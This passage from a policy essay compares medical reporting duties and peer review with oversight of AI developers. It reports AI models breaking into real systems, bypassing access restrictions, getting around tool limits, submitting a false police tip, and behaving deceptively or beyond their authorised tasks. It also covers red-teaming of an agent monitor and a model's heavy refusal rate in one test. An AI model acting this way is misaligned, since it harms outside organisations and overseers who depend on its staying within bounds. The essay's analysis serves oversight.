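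In the 14 months to December 2012, the regulator received 819 mandatory reports about practitioners outside New South Wales. Half arrived within 18 days of the alleged behaviour. Both professions were known in 697 cases, and in 80% of these, people had reported members of their own profession. Nurses reported doctors in only 20 cases (3%), while doctors reported nurses in 51. Australia has far more nurses than doctors, and nurses routinely see doctors at work, so the law seems to have done little to make it easier to report someone more powerful.

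*Health Impairment Notifications About Doctors to the Australian Medical Regulator, 2012–2022* (Bismark, Hettiarachchi and colleagues, 2026) examined ten years of reports that a doctor was unsafe because of illness, addiction or mental decline. One of the researchers ran the regulator during that period. The study, which also leaves out New South Wales, counted 1,732 notifications about 1,258 doctors, 1.1% of those registered. Of these notifications, 536 (30.9%) were mandatory and the rest were voluntary, including 247 that doctors made about themselves.

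By June 2024 the regulator had decided 1,708 of the cases. In 367 of them (21.5%), it restricted the doctor's practice or, in 13 cases, removed the doctor from practice. Another 210 doctors gave a voluntary undertaking. The earlier Australian study of complaints counted undertakings as restrictions. Counting them the same way here raises the share to 34%, compared with about one in ten for complaints of every kind.

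### Whether the duty made anyone speak up

None of these figures can show that the duty increased reporting. The ten-year study begins two years after the law took effect. The law also took effect alongside national registration and a new national regulator, so Bismark and colleagues concluded in 2014 that they could not compare reporting before and after it. Reports labelled "mandatory" can include ones that would have been made without the law. A hospital director who would have reported a drunken surgeon in 2009 would also have done so in 2012, but the later report would have been classed as mandatory. The high rate of restrictions suggests that many of the reports were serious, but not that the law produced them.

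Some partial comparisons exist, but they don't settle much. Goiran and colleagues reproduce the regulator's counts of mandatory reports about doctors, which rose 35%, from 221 in 2011–12 to 299 in 2012–13, perhaps because more people had heard of the law. Both years fall after the law began, so the counts can't be used to compare reporting before and after it.

The nearest thing to a before-and-after test of mandatory reporting is a change Australia made in 2019. It raised the threshold at which doctors must report a doctor they are treating, from a "risk of substantial harm" to a "substantial risk of harm". If the duty had been making reluctant doctors report, reports would probably have fallen. Bismark and colleagues found no substantial fall, but there had been fewer than 20 such reports a year before the change, so a fall of a third would be hard to detect.

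Western Australia exempts treating practitioners altogether from the duty to report. In 2012–13 it had about 28 mandatory reports per 10,000 doctors, compared with 18 in Victoria and 58 in South Australia, neither of which had the exemption. The text of the law does not explain the difference between Victoria and South Australia. People in some states may have known less about the duty, or regulators there may have publicised it less.

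Much impairment among doctors probably still goes unreported. Bismark and colleagues cite an American estimate that about 3% of doctors a year have a health condition severe enough to impair them. Their analysis covers roughly 725,000 years of registration. At that rate, there would be about 22,000 doctor-years of impairment, but there were only 1,732 notifications. The estimate is shaky, and a doctor who takes sick leave or gets effective treatment need not be reported, but those exceptions would have to cover more than nine in ten cases to explain the difference.

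The American evidence is similar. Many states already had reporting laws for impaired doctors when DesRoches and colleagues found that a third of the doctors who knew of a dangerous colleague had not reported the latest case. The laws may still have helped, since even more doctors might have stayed silent without them. A legal duty also gives people who report a colleague an answer when the colleague asks why they did it. But no one knows whether such a duty worked in Australia, so claiming that it did is not a sound argument for imposing one on AI companies.

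### Whose reports lead to action

The best argument for encouraging insiders to report breaches is the outcome of their reports. Spittal and colleagues used the earlier cohort of Australian complaints to compare how the odds of a notification ending in a restriction varied with who made it, adjusting for the type of complaint and the profession.

| Who notified the regulator | Notifications | Odds of a restriction, compared with a patient's report |
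|---|---|---|
| Patient or relative | 2,741 | 1 |
| Complaints commissioner | 2,508 | 1.0 |
| Fellow practitioner | 1,079 | 2.9 |
| The practitioner concerned | 202 | 4.0 |
| Another agency | 441 | 5.3 |
| Employer | 789 | 6.9 |

These ratios compare odds, not probabilities. If five in every 100 reports from patients ended in a restriction, about 13 in 100 from colleagues and 27 in 100 from employers would. The figures cover ten health professions, so those for doctors alone may differ.

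Colleagues and employers may be better at recognising bad practice, or they may report only the worst cases. Spittal and colleagues also suggest that boards dominated by professionals may take professionals' reports more seriously. An AI regulator should read insiders' reports first, but it should not assume that outsiders' complaints are worthless.

Hospitals were the most productive source of reports about doctors in Australia, but they have no counterpart in AI. A hospital has power over the doctors it employs and holds their records, whereas a frontier developer has no employer to report it. An engineer who reports the company is in a position more like that of a nurse reporting a doctor, and nurses rarely did so even when they had a legal duty to report.

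### When fear of punishment keeps people quiet

Doctors' organisations opposed the Australian law because they thought it would make patients less safe. A doctor who drinks too much and knows that a psychiatrist must report it may avoid the psychiatrist and carry on operating. Goiran and colleagues, who want every state to adopt Western Australia's exemption, cite a survey in which 34% of doctors named the effect on their registration as a barrier to seeking help for mental illness. They also quote the president of the Australian Medical Association in Queensland, who said calls to a doctors' health service had halved since the law took effect.

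This evidence is weak. Only 27% of the doctors approached answered the survey, and there was no earlier survey to compare it with. Many of the health services kept no proper records of calls, as Goiran and colleagues acknowledge, and the association was campaigning against the law at the time. The duty also did not stop all impaired doctors from coming forward, since 247 later reported their own impairment. Even so, the exemption looks sensible. Treating doctors made only ten of the 4,709 notifications about doctors in 2012–13, so the regulator would lose very little information, and the exemption might persuade some sick doctors to get help.

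The British case of Hadiza Bawa-Garba raised a related fear, that doctors who are candid about their own mistakes will suffer for it. Bawa-Garba was a trainee paediatrician in Leicester when a six-year-old boy, Jack Adcock, died of sepsis in her care in 2011. She had made serious errors while covering for absent colleagues on a day when a computer failure delayed test results. A jury convicted her of gross negligence manslaughter in 2015, and a tribunal suspended her from practice for 12 months. The GMC thought this too lenient and appealed, and in January 2018 the High Court struck her off. The Court of Appeal restored the suspension that August.

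Thousands of doctors protested, partly because many believed the prosecution's evidence against her included her written reflections on the case. British doctors write such reflections as part of their training and appraisals. Her defence organisation said the jury never saw the reflections in her training portfolio, but by then some doctors were advising each other to write nothing down. In 2018, a government review under Norman Williams recommended that regulators lose the power to demand reflective notes and that the GMC lose its right to appeal against tribunal decisions. The government accepted both recommendations.

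It is hard to say how much the case reduced doctors' candour, because the evidence consists mostly of what doctors said they would do. The case also concerns admitting one's own errors, so it is weak evidence about whether people will report somebody else. But the doctors were reacting to something that apparently had not happened, and a regulator could not have prevented that reaction by behaving well in private. The rule about what investigators may use therefore has to be public before an accident happens.

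The same problem will arise in AI companies. After a model does something dangerous, the engineers who configured the test know best what went wrong. If what they report could end their careers, the company's lawyers will tell them to say as little as possible.

### From employee to regulator

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign, although the equity made up about 85% of his family's wealth. After Vox reported on the agreements, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised, and the company released most former employees from them. In July 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained similar clauses. It said it would not enforce them against anyone who raised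 safety concerns, and later added a similar promise to its Responsible Scaling Policy.

Few doctors in the American survey can have faced a loss that large. The legal right to report is also not enough by itself, because an employee who has signed one of these agreements may not know which parts a court would uphold. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking companies to drop such clauses and let staff take concerns to regulators anonymously. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower law protects people who report illegal conduct, whereas breaking a voluntary promise is often legal.

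California's SB 53 partly closes this gap. Since January 2026, a frontier developer may not punish certain employees for telling the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a breach of the law, or about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. SB 53 makes a large developer's published framework binding, so the same protection covers reports that the developer has broken it.

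But these protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who works on training data and notices a falsified test result would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. That law covers violations of statutes and regulations, so it might not help someone who reports a breach of a promise made outside the company's legal framework, such as one in Anthropic's voluntary policy. SB 53 also defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage, and most broken promises will fall well short of that.

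European law is broader. Since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act, and it protects contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. Authorities must normally acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months, which directly addresses the belief among some doctors that nothing would happen if they reported. The directive also protects people who go to the press, but generally only if official channels have failed or the danger is imminent.

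The United States had no federal law written for AI whistleblowers when Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill to create one in May 2025. However, securities law already helps when a developer repeats a safety promise in a filing to investors. An employee who knows the promise is false can report it to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and companies may not stop staff from reporting possible violations. The commission can pay informants between 10% and 30% of the money it collects in large cases.

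### From company to regulator

The developer holds the logs, so it can report far more than any employee could, but it also has the least reason to. The deadlines in SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's code are meant to overcome that reluctance. However, SB 53's deadline runs from the day the developer discovers an incident, so a developer can avoid having to report by not looking for incidents.

Even a company that searches for breaches can miss some, as Anthropic found in 2026. On 30 July it disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the real internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company had found the three incidents by searching about 141,000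 records of model activity. The search missed some records, and when staff came across them in August while gathering material for METR, they found a fourth incident, from January.

Nobody noticed the miss for about seven months, until Anthropic was preparing to show its records to an outsider. The company then searched roughly 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. It deserves credit for publishing the miss, which it could have left out. But the episode suggests that a duty to report will achieve little without a duty to search, and that someone outside the company should occasionally ask to see the records.

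### From company to public

Anthropic's wider disclosure of 9 October 2026, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, describes four kinds of model behaviour: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, bypassing restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to get around a tool's limits. The company considered these much less severe than the earlier break-ins and said the real-world effects had been minimal. It briefed the White House and notified every government agency involved.

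One of the forms was a tip about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages on 18 July. It filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about the case. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to detectives.

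The Philadelphia police knew nothing about the incident until Anthropic told them on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026). That was 81 days after Anthropic's AI sent the false tip. By comparison, half of Australia's mandatory reports reached the regulator within 18 days, although that figure excludes cases nobody reported. Most of the delay seems to have come before Anthropic noticed the tip. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) relays a report that the company discovered it only after more than two months. If so, Anthropic told the police within about three weeks of finding out.

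Had the tip been more convincing, detectives could have spent those 81 days on a false lead or questioned an innocent person. SB 53 would almost certainly not have required Anthropic to report the incident, because nobody was hurt and nothing about it was catastrophic. Anthropic disclosed it voluntarily and chose how much detail to give. It withheld the names of the organisations involved, at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. This is a fair reason, but withholding the names also prevents outsiders from checking the company's description of the harm as minimal. They can check it in the Philadelphia case because the police made their own statement. An affected organisation is a witness whom the company does not employ, which is a good reason to require companies to notify it promptly.

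### Wording a duty for AI developers

A duty to report would have to cover both the people inside a developer and the developer itself. With time limits that are only illustrative, it might read:

> Anyone who works or has worked for the developer, including contractors, may tell the regulator if they reasonably believe that the developer has broken a published commitment on safety or ethics. The officer who approves releases and the head of trust and safety must do so within 7 days, unless the regulator has confirmed that it already knows. No contract may prevent a report, and the developer may not penalise anyone for a report made in good faith. The regulator must keep the name of anyone who reports confidential and tell them its decision within 90 days. At least once a month, the developer must search its records for cases in which a model acted on an outside system without permission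 or gave false information to an outside party. Within 72 hours of finding a serious case, it must notify the regulator and those affected, stating when the event happened and when the developer found it. It must publish an account within 30 days and list minor cases every three months.

Under this text, only two officers at each company have a duty to report breaches, while everyone else has a protected right to report them. A duty on every engineer would be hard to enforce and could encourage people to avoid learning anything they would have to report. The two officers can't easily claim that a problem was not their responsibility. They also need the duty most, because it lets them tell the chief executive that they had no choice.

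A broken commitment is enough to trigger a report, whether or not the breach was illegal or could have led to a catastrophe. Under the Australian threshold of "reasonable belief", an engineer needs more than a rumour but doesn't have to prove a case before speaking. With the regulator's confirmation, insiders don't have to assume that somebody else has dealt with the matter, and the 90-day reply is meant to reassure those who expect to be ignored.

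Confidentiality will be harder to protect than in medicine. Perhaps only five people in a company have seen a particular test result, so the chief executive can guess which of them reported the breach, whereas hundreds of people in a hospital may have seen a surgeon's work. The regulator could reduce the risk by demanding the same documents from every developer on a regular schedule, so that a request prompted by a report looks like any other.

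Publishing both dates would show whether a company was slow to notice a breach or slow to report it. Only serious cases should require a 72-hour notice, because a regulator who receives thousands of notices about models using link shorteners will miss the one about the murder. Companies will be tempted to classify too many cases as minor, but the quarterly list at least lets the regulator see which cases they classified that way.

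To encourage candour, the duty to report also needs a rule that engineers' own accounts to an incident review cannot be used to discipline them unless they acted deliberately or lied. The company should not get this protection. The regulator can take prompt reporting by the company into account, but hiding an incident should be a separate breach, and a more serious one than most incidents.

Whoever introduces the reporting duty should open the confidential channel some months before the duty begins and count the reports it receives. Australia changed its whole system at once, so it can no longer find out what the duty added. The counts will be small because there are so few developers, but even a handful of reports made voluntarily would give a later reviewer a baseline.

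## Checking the work through peer review and outside audit

After someone reports a possible breach, an expert must examine the evidence and decide whether the problem is real. In American hospitals, a peer review committee mostly does this. According to *Professional Self-Regulation in Medicine* (2022), a hospital must have such a committee before it can treat patients or receive money from Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people.

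A peer review case usually begins with a bad outcome, such as an unexpected death. A doctor reads the patient's chart and compares the treatment with what competent colleagues would have done. The peer review committee consists of doctors from several specialties, with help from nurses, safety staff and lawyers. Its findings go to a committee of senior doctors and then to the hospital's governing body, which decides. A hospital might examine a few dozen cases a month. The members are unpaid, and procedures vary widely between hospitals.

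### Why Congress protected the reviewers

Doctors can use peer review to force out a competitor. In the 1970s Timothy Patrick, a surgeon in Astoria, Oregon, turned down a partnership in the town's main clinic and opened his own practice. Doctors from the clinic later took part in a review of his work at the town's only hospital, and he resigned rather than risk losing his privileges there. He sued the clinic's doctors under competition law and won about $2.2 million.

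The lawsuit alarmed reviewers elsewhere, since a surgeon who loses privileges after an honest review can easily claim it was dishonest. In 1986 Congress passed the Health Care Quality Improvement Act. It protects reviewers from damages if they made a reasonable effort to find the facts, gave the doctor notice and a hearing, and reasonably believed that the action was justified and would improve care. Courts presume that reviewers met these conditions unless the doctor proves otherwise.

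The same Act created the NPDB and required hospitals to report to it. A hospital that substantially fails to report can lose its immunity for three years, though the government seems to have rarely, if ever, imposed this penalty.

The Act also made NPDB reports confidential, but state laws provide most of the protection for the committee's own records by keeping them out of malpractice suits. A surgeon who expects a patient's lawyer to read the minutes will probably admit very little.

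### How far reviewers agree

Reviewers' judgements are inconsistent, which makes all this protection harder to defend. Goldman (1992), in *The Reliability of Peer Assessments of Quality of Care*, reviewed 12 studies and found that doctors agreed only slightly more often than they would by chance. In *Estimating Hospital Deaths Due to Medical Errors*, Hayward and Hofer (2001) had 14 specialists make 383 reviews of 111 deaths at veterans' hospitals, rating whether better care could have prevented each death. With two reviewers per death, the reliability of these ratings was 0.34, on a scale from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (perfect consistency).

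Reviewers also judge care by how the patient fared. In *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) gave 112 anaesthetists descriptions of real cases, some with the outcome altered. When the researchers changed a temporary injury to a permanent one but left the treatment the same, the share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points.

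A single reviewer's opinion is weak evidence, though doctors presumably agree more about gross incompetence than about the ordinary cases in these studies. People who review an AI developer's decision to release a model should write down their judgements separately before discussing them, and where possible before learning whether the model caused any harm. Reviewers who know the outcome will tend to excuse a reckless release that happened to go well.

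### Hospitals that never report anyone

*Hospitals Drop the Ball on Physician Oversight*, a 2009 report by Public Citizen, found that 49% of American hospitals had not sent the National Practitioner Data Bank any reports about a doctor's privileges by the end of 2007, more than 17 years after it opened. The government had expected about 5,000 such reports a year and received about 650. It is hard to believe that nearly half of all hospitals went 17 years without a doctor whose privileges needed to be restricted for more than 30 days, though a small rural hospital might have had nobody to report and the government's forecast may have been poor.

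Some hospitals avoid reporting by keeping a suspension to 30 days or less, or by calling it a leave of absence. Others arrange for the doctor to leave. A resignation during an investigation is reportable, so the hospital can let the doctor resign before it formally opens an investigation or after it closes one. *A case for revisiting peer review* (Hill, Martelli and Kuo, 2018) cites a study for the California legislature which found that organisations often press doctors to resign in ways that don't trigger a report, because the formal process is so long and expensive. It also cites a study of five veterans' hospitals, which had properly reported only one of nine disciplined doctors, and most of the others were probably practising elsewhere.

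The neurosurgeon Christopher Duntsch is the best-known example of what can follow. He began operating at Baylor Regional Medical Center at Plano, near Dallas, in 2011. In February 2012, an operation he performed left his friend Jerry Summers unable to move his arms or legs. Duntsch stopped operating but returned in March, and his patient Kellie Martin bled to death after a routine back operation. He resigned in April with a letter from the hospital that described all concerns about him as closed, according to ProPublica's *A Surgeon So Bad It Was Criminal* (2018). The hospital did not report him to the NPDB because his break had lasted less than 31 days and his resignation was technically voluntary.

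Dallas Medical Center gave Duntsch temporary privileges in July 2012. Within days one patient, Floella Brown, was dying and another, Mary Efurd, could barely move her legs. The surgeon who repaired Efurd's spine was so shocked that he wondered whether Duntsch was an impostor, and he complained to the Texas Medical Board. The board suspended Duntsch's licence nearly a year later, in June 2013. He had kept operating at other hospitals in the meantime. By ProPublica's count, he had harmed 33 of his 37 patients in the Dallas area. In 2017 a jury convicted him over Efurd's operation, and he received a life sentence.

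Hospital peer review is set up to get dangerous surgeons out of the hospital's own operating rooms, and Baylor's managers did that. But the way they did it harmed patients at the next hospital. Even a prompt report might not have protected those patients, since medical boards often take no action against doctors whom hospitals report. But a hospital must query the NPDB before it appoints a doctor, so a report would at least have warned Dallas Medical Center.

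### A peer review system that worked

The best documented success comes from California's prisons. By 2005 the state admitted that its prison medical system was causing a needless prisoner death every six or seven days. The state's own expert witness said the prisons would hire any doctor with "a license, a pulse, and a pair of shoes". The court found that peer review was either "bogus" or absent. A federal judge took control of the medical system from the state and gave it to a receiver, who started work in 2006.

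A new peer review committee covered all 33 prisons. It found doctors to investigate largely through reviews of prisoners' deaths, so it did not have to wait for complaints. It could then read up to 60 of a doctor's charts to see whether one bad case was part of a pattern, and use competency tests by a university. Between June 2005 and July 2007, it took action against 56 doctors. Many others left in anticipation, and the receiver raised salaries to attract better replacements.

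Hill and colleagues found that the age-adjusted death rate from natural causes began falling in 2007, from 138.7 a year per 100,000 prisoners to 106.4. In a population of about 170,000, that is roughly 55 fewer deaths a year. Hill and colleagues credit the removal of bad doctors, because most of the receiver's other reforms, such as electronic pharmacy records and training in asthma treatment, came later.

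That explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes from one prison system with no comparison group. Higher pay and better recruits may have contributed as much as the committee. The improvement also appears only in the second half of 2007, and the death rate rose again in late 2009, though it stayed below the old average. Hill was not a neutral observer, because he had helped to lead the receiver's reforms. But the finding went against his earlier view, since he had favoured the later reforms and criticised the pursuit of individual doctors.

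The prisons also reported their findings to California's medical board. They filed 70 of the 265 reports the board received in two years, or 26%. Yet they had only about 370 posts for doctors, equal to roughly 0.3% of the state's 130,000 or so licensed doctors. Prison doctors were unusually bad, but a gap this wide suggests that other employers were reporting very little.

The committee had advantages that hospital review committees usually lack. Its members reviewed doctors across the whole state instead of only their partners and friends. A court was watching, and the receiver publicly filed summaries of the deaths, often with the names of doctors and patients. The doctors' union came to support the process, partly because it included a fair hearing that survived legal challenge. Nobody can tell from one case which of these advantages was essential.

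### Who pays for a finding

An ordinary hospital bears most of the burden when its own committee finds that a surgeon is dangerous. It loses the income the surgeon brings in, which for a neurosurgeon can be millions of dollars a year. It may face years of hearings and a lawsuit from the surgeon, and injured patients will ask when it first knew. If the committee doesn't find the danger, or finds it and doesn't report it, much of the harm falls on patients elsewhere. Because the review is secret, outsiders can't compare the committee's decision with the evidence, which makes staying silent even safer for the hospital.

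Secrecy makes people more willing to talk to the committee, so a law could keep what they say confidential. That reason doesn't justify hiding how many cases the committee examined, what it decided or when a surgeon stopped operating, and the law could require the hospital to publish this information.

AI developers face the same drawbacks. A safety team that finds a serious flaw delays a product while competitors keep selling theirs, and it creates a document that regulators and investors may later read. Developers can use their own staff, a rival company or an independent auditor to check their work, and each has a different weakness.

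| | Internal safety team | Rival developer | Independent auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Potentially everything | Usually only models that customers can use | Whatever the developer or the law allows |
| Independence | Low, since managers control careers and budgets | Free of the developer, but competes with it | Higher, but may depend on being invited back |
| Payment | Salary, often with shares in the company | Its own budget | A fee from the developer, donations or public money |
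| Right to publish | Only with the company's consent | By agreement | By agreement, often with redactions |

Internal review can stop a release. On 28 September 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. These tests check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI gave up a planned launch in a very competitive market, and a different model, GPT-6.2 Astra, followed in November.

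This is good evidence that a company's safety staff sometimes influence its decisions. It can't show how often they are overruled, because a release that went ahead over their objections would look like any other from outside. OpenAI also set the standard and ran the tests. Developers have begun to use their own products as reviewers too. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August includes a section in which Claude reviews the company's assessment of whether its models might be dangerously misaligned. Claude may well catch errors, but its review shouldn't count as an independent check.

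Rival companies have the expertise to review each other. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's released models. Anthropic found that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, were more willing than its own to cooperate with misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy. Both companies published their criticisms, which most hospital committees do not do. But Patrick's experience shows the danger of letting competitors decide whether someone may keep working, and no developer would show a rival its training methods. Rivals are therefore useful for testing released models but not much use for checking what happens inside the company.

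### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR, the non-profit that also keeps the index of safety frameworks, has come closest to an independent audit of a frontier developer. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They were trying to measure how much AI was speeding up the company's research. This matters for safety because a developer whose models build their successors may move faster than anyone can check.

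The evaluators held about 15 interviews and saw data on training, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI inside the company. The data included benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one, according to METR's description, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The evaluators also learned when a model had become available to most of Anthropic's employees, a date that outsiders do not normally see. Anthropic could refuse individual requests. The evaluators neither asked for nor got direct access to the unreleased models, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026).

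Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times. The main public evidence is an index combining many benchmarks, on which Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure was 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores understated what its models could do.

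METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October, and was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. But AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Setting up an experiment faster does not shorten the wait for its result.

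The public can check only part of this. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redacted material includes estimates of how fast algorithms were improving and details of what might slow progress. Anthropic said it withheld the information because it could help other developers speed up. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check and said the details were commercially sensitive.

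The reason for not publishing the full version is fair. If the worry is that AI research is moving too fast, publishing instructions for speeding it up would be perverse. But that doesn't justify keeping the full version from every public authority. A regulator bound to secrecy could read the evidence without passing it to a competitor, and Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena it.

METR did have the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. This is an advance on hospital peer review, in which outsiders usually don't know that a file exists. It is also better than METR's previous terms, under which Anthropic could veto publication of an October review of another part of its August risk report, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.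 Anthropic didn't use the veto or redact anything, but readers had to take that on trust.

METR's criticism of the August report shows why access to private documents matters. As Brinsa recounts, Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Two was the threshold in the company's own policy. The private version was less definite, with a central estimate just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

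In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Anthropic's public statement may have been literally true, but outsiders could not have known how close it was to being false. Similarly, a hospital can truthfully say it had nothing to report if it suspends a surgeon for 30 days, one day short of the reporting threshold.

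METR had disagreed with the company before. METR (2026) reviewed the February risk report in May and did not think it adequately supported its conclusion on the same subject, partly because a staff survey was too small and its questions too coarse to show much about the overall risk.

Anthropic declared the threshold met on 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) notes that the company had already told investors it "may imminently meet" the threshold, so METR's assessment may not have changed what Anthropic did. The assessment did let outsiders reach their own view. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the redacted evidence, concluded from the public version and the text of Anthropic's policy that the company had already crossed the threshold.

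METR took no fee from Anthropic, only free use of its models, but it is still not fully independent. It acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. One member of its team had also discussed a role at Anthropic and received an offer, which they declined. A colleague without the conflict checked that person's work. METR handled the conflict properly by disclosing it, but such conflicts will recur because the few people who can evaluate a frontier model are the people developers most want to hire.

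### Proposals for auditing and accreditation

According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators should understand how tests of frontier models go wrong, hold no equity in the developer and not depend on it financially or operationally. These criteria are sensible, but the developer applies them itself. One of the evaluators Anthropic chose is the consultancy Accenture, which also partners with Anthropic to sell services based on Claude.

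*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by the former OpenAI policy adviser Miles Brundage and colleagues, is the most developed proposal for an auditing system. It defines four assurance levels so that readers can tell a thorough audit from a superficial one. At the lowest level, auditors examine one system for a limited time with limited access. At the highest, they check the company continuously and could detect an attempt to deceive them. Existing audits are far below the highest level, since METR acknowledged in 2025 that its practices would not hold up against a developer trying to game a review.

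Lawmakers have been more cautious about requiring outside checks. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have made large developers hire an independent auditor every year from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement before passing the bill. Under the EU's code of practice, outside evaluators should normally test the most capable models, except in cases such as when the developer can't find a qualified evaluator. Amodei has proposed that government agencies license outside evaluators.

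Another Californian bill, SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have let the state approve private organisations to certify AI models, and certification would have helped developers defend themselves in some lawsuits. Developers might have chosen the most lenient certifier. Accreditation sets a minimum standard of competence, but accredited auditors still have an incentive to be lenient because they want to be hired again.

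An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that auditors report more accurately when the companies they audit don't choose or pay them and someone checks their work. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied 473 factories that were legally required to have their pollution audited. Ordinarily each factory chose and paid its auditor, and the auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a factory as compliant, and the factories then polluted less.

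The experiment changed several things at once, so the central fund may not account for the whole effect. Pollution also has a true value that a second auditor can measure, but the risk from a model does not always have one. Still, the experiment is much stronger evidence on how to pay reviewers than anything from medicine. An AI regulator could copy the arrangement by charging every frontier developer a fee, assigning the auditors itself and paying a second team to repeat part of each audit. Because there are so few qualified auditors, it would have to rotate them instead of drawing from a large pool.

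Cotra (2026) raises a more basic objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Cotra argues that the science of losing control of AI is so young that companies make few claims an auditor could cleanly confirm or refute, and that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Accreditation makes this worse if it makes a guess look certified. Medical peer reviewers could hardly agree about a patient's chart even with a century of shared practice behind them, and auditors of AI risk have almost none.

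The objection applies mainly to judging whether a model is safe. An auditor needs no theory of AI risk to check whether a company ran the tests it promised. Auditors should sign off on such facts and publish their opinions about risk separately, including any disagreements, as METR did when it disclosed that its team was not unanimous.

### What an auditor has to see

The evidence an auditor needs depends on the promise. For three common ones, it would include at least the following.

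| Commitment | What the auditor must see |
|---|---|
| Test each model before release | The dated test plan; complete logs, including failed and abandoned tests; the date staff first used the model; proof that the company released the version it had tested |
| Protect model weights | A list of every copy and everyone who can reach it; access logs; past security incidents; the results of attempts to steal the weights |
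| Reserve staff or computing power for safety | Records from the system that allocates computing jobs; staff lists and descriptions of their work; the company's total computing power; a definition of "safety" fixed in advance |

For the testing commitment, the auditor can have the company compute a digital fingerprint of the model, a short code that changes if anyone alters the weights, at the time of the test and again at release. If the two codes match, the auditor knows the company released the version it tested, without learning anything else about the model. The auditor could not tell from logs alone whether the company had tried hard to find dangerous behaviour, so it should also repeat some of the tests. METR could answer its question about the pace of research without using the unreleased models, but not using them would leave a serious gap in an audit of this commitment.

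An auditor of weight security needs permission to attack the company's systems, but it doesn't need a copy of the weights, which would give thieves another target. In a three-week exercise inside OpenAI, METR and the research group Redwood Research found vulnerabilities in the system that monitors the company's own AI agents, according to Bot Mutiny. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected the system in actual use, but METR has not verified this. The auditor should therefore be able to come back and repeat the attack. The details can stay confidential until the company has fixed the flaw, but the auditor should publish that an attack succeeded and the date of the repair.

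The third commitment is probably the hardest to check, even though it looks like simple arithmetic. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a team working on how to control superintelligent AI. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received anything close to that, and that managers had repeatedly refused its requests. Because the promise set no yearly schedule, OpenAI could have answered that the rest was coming later.

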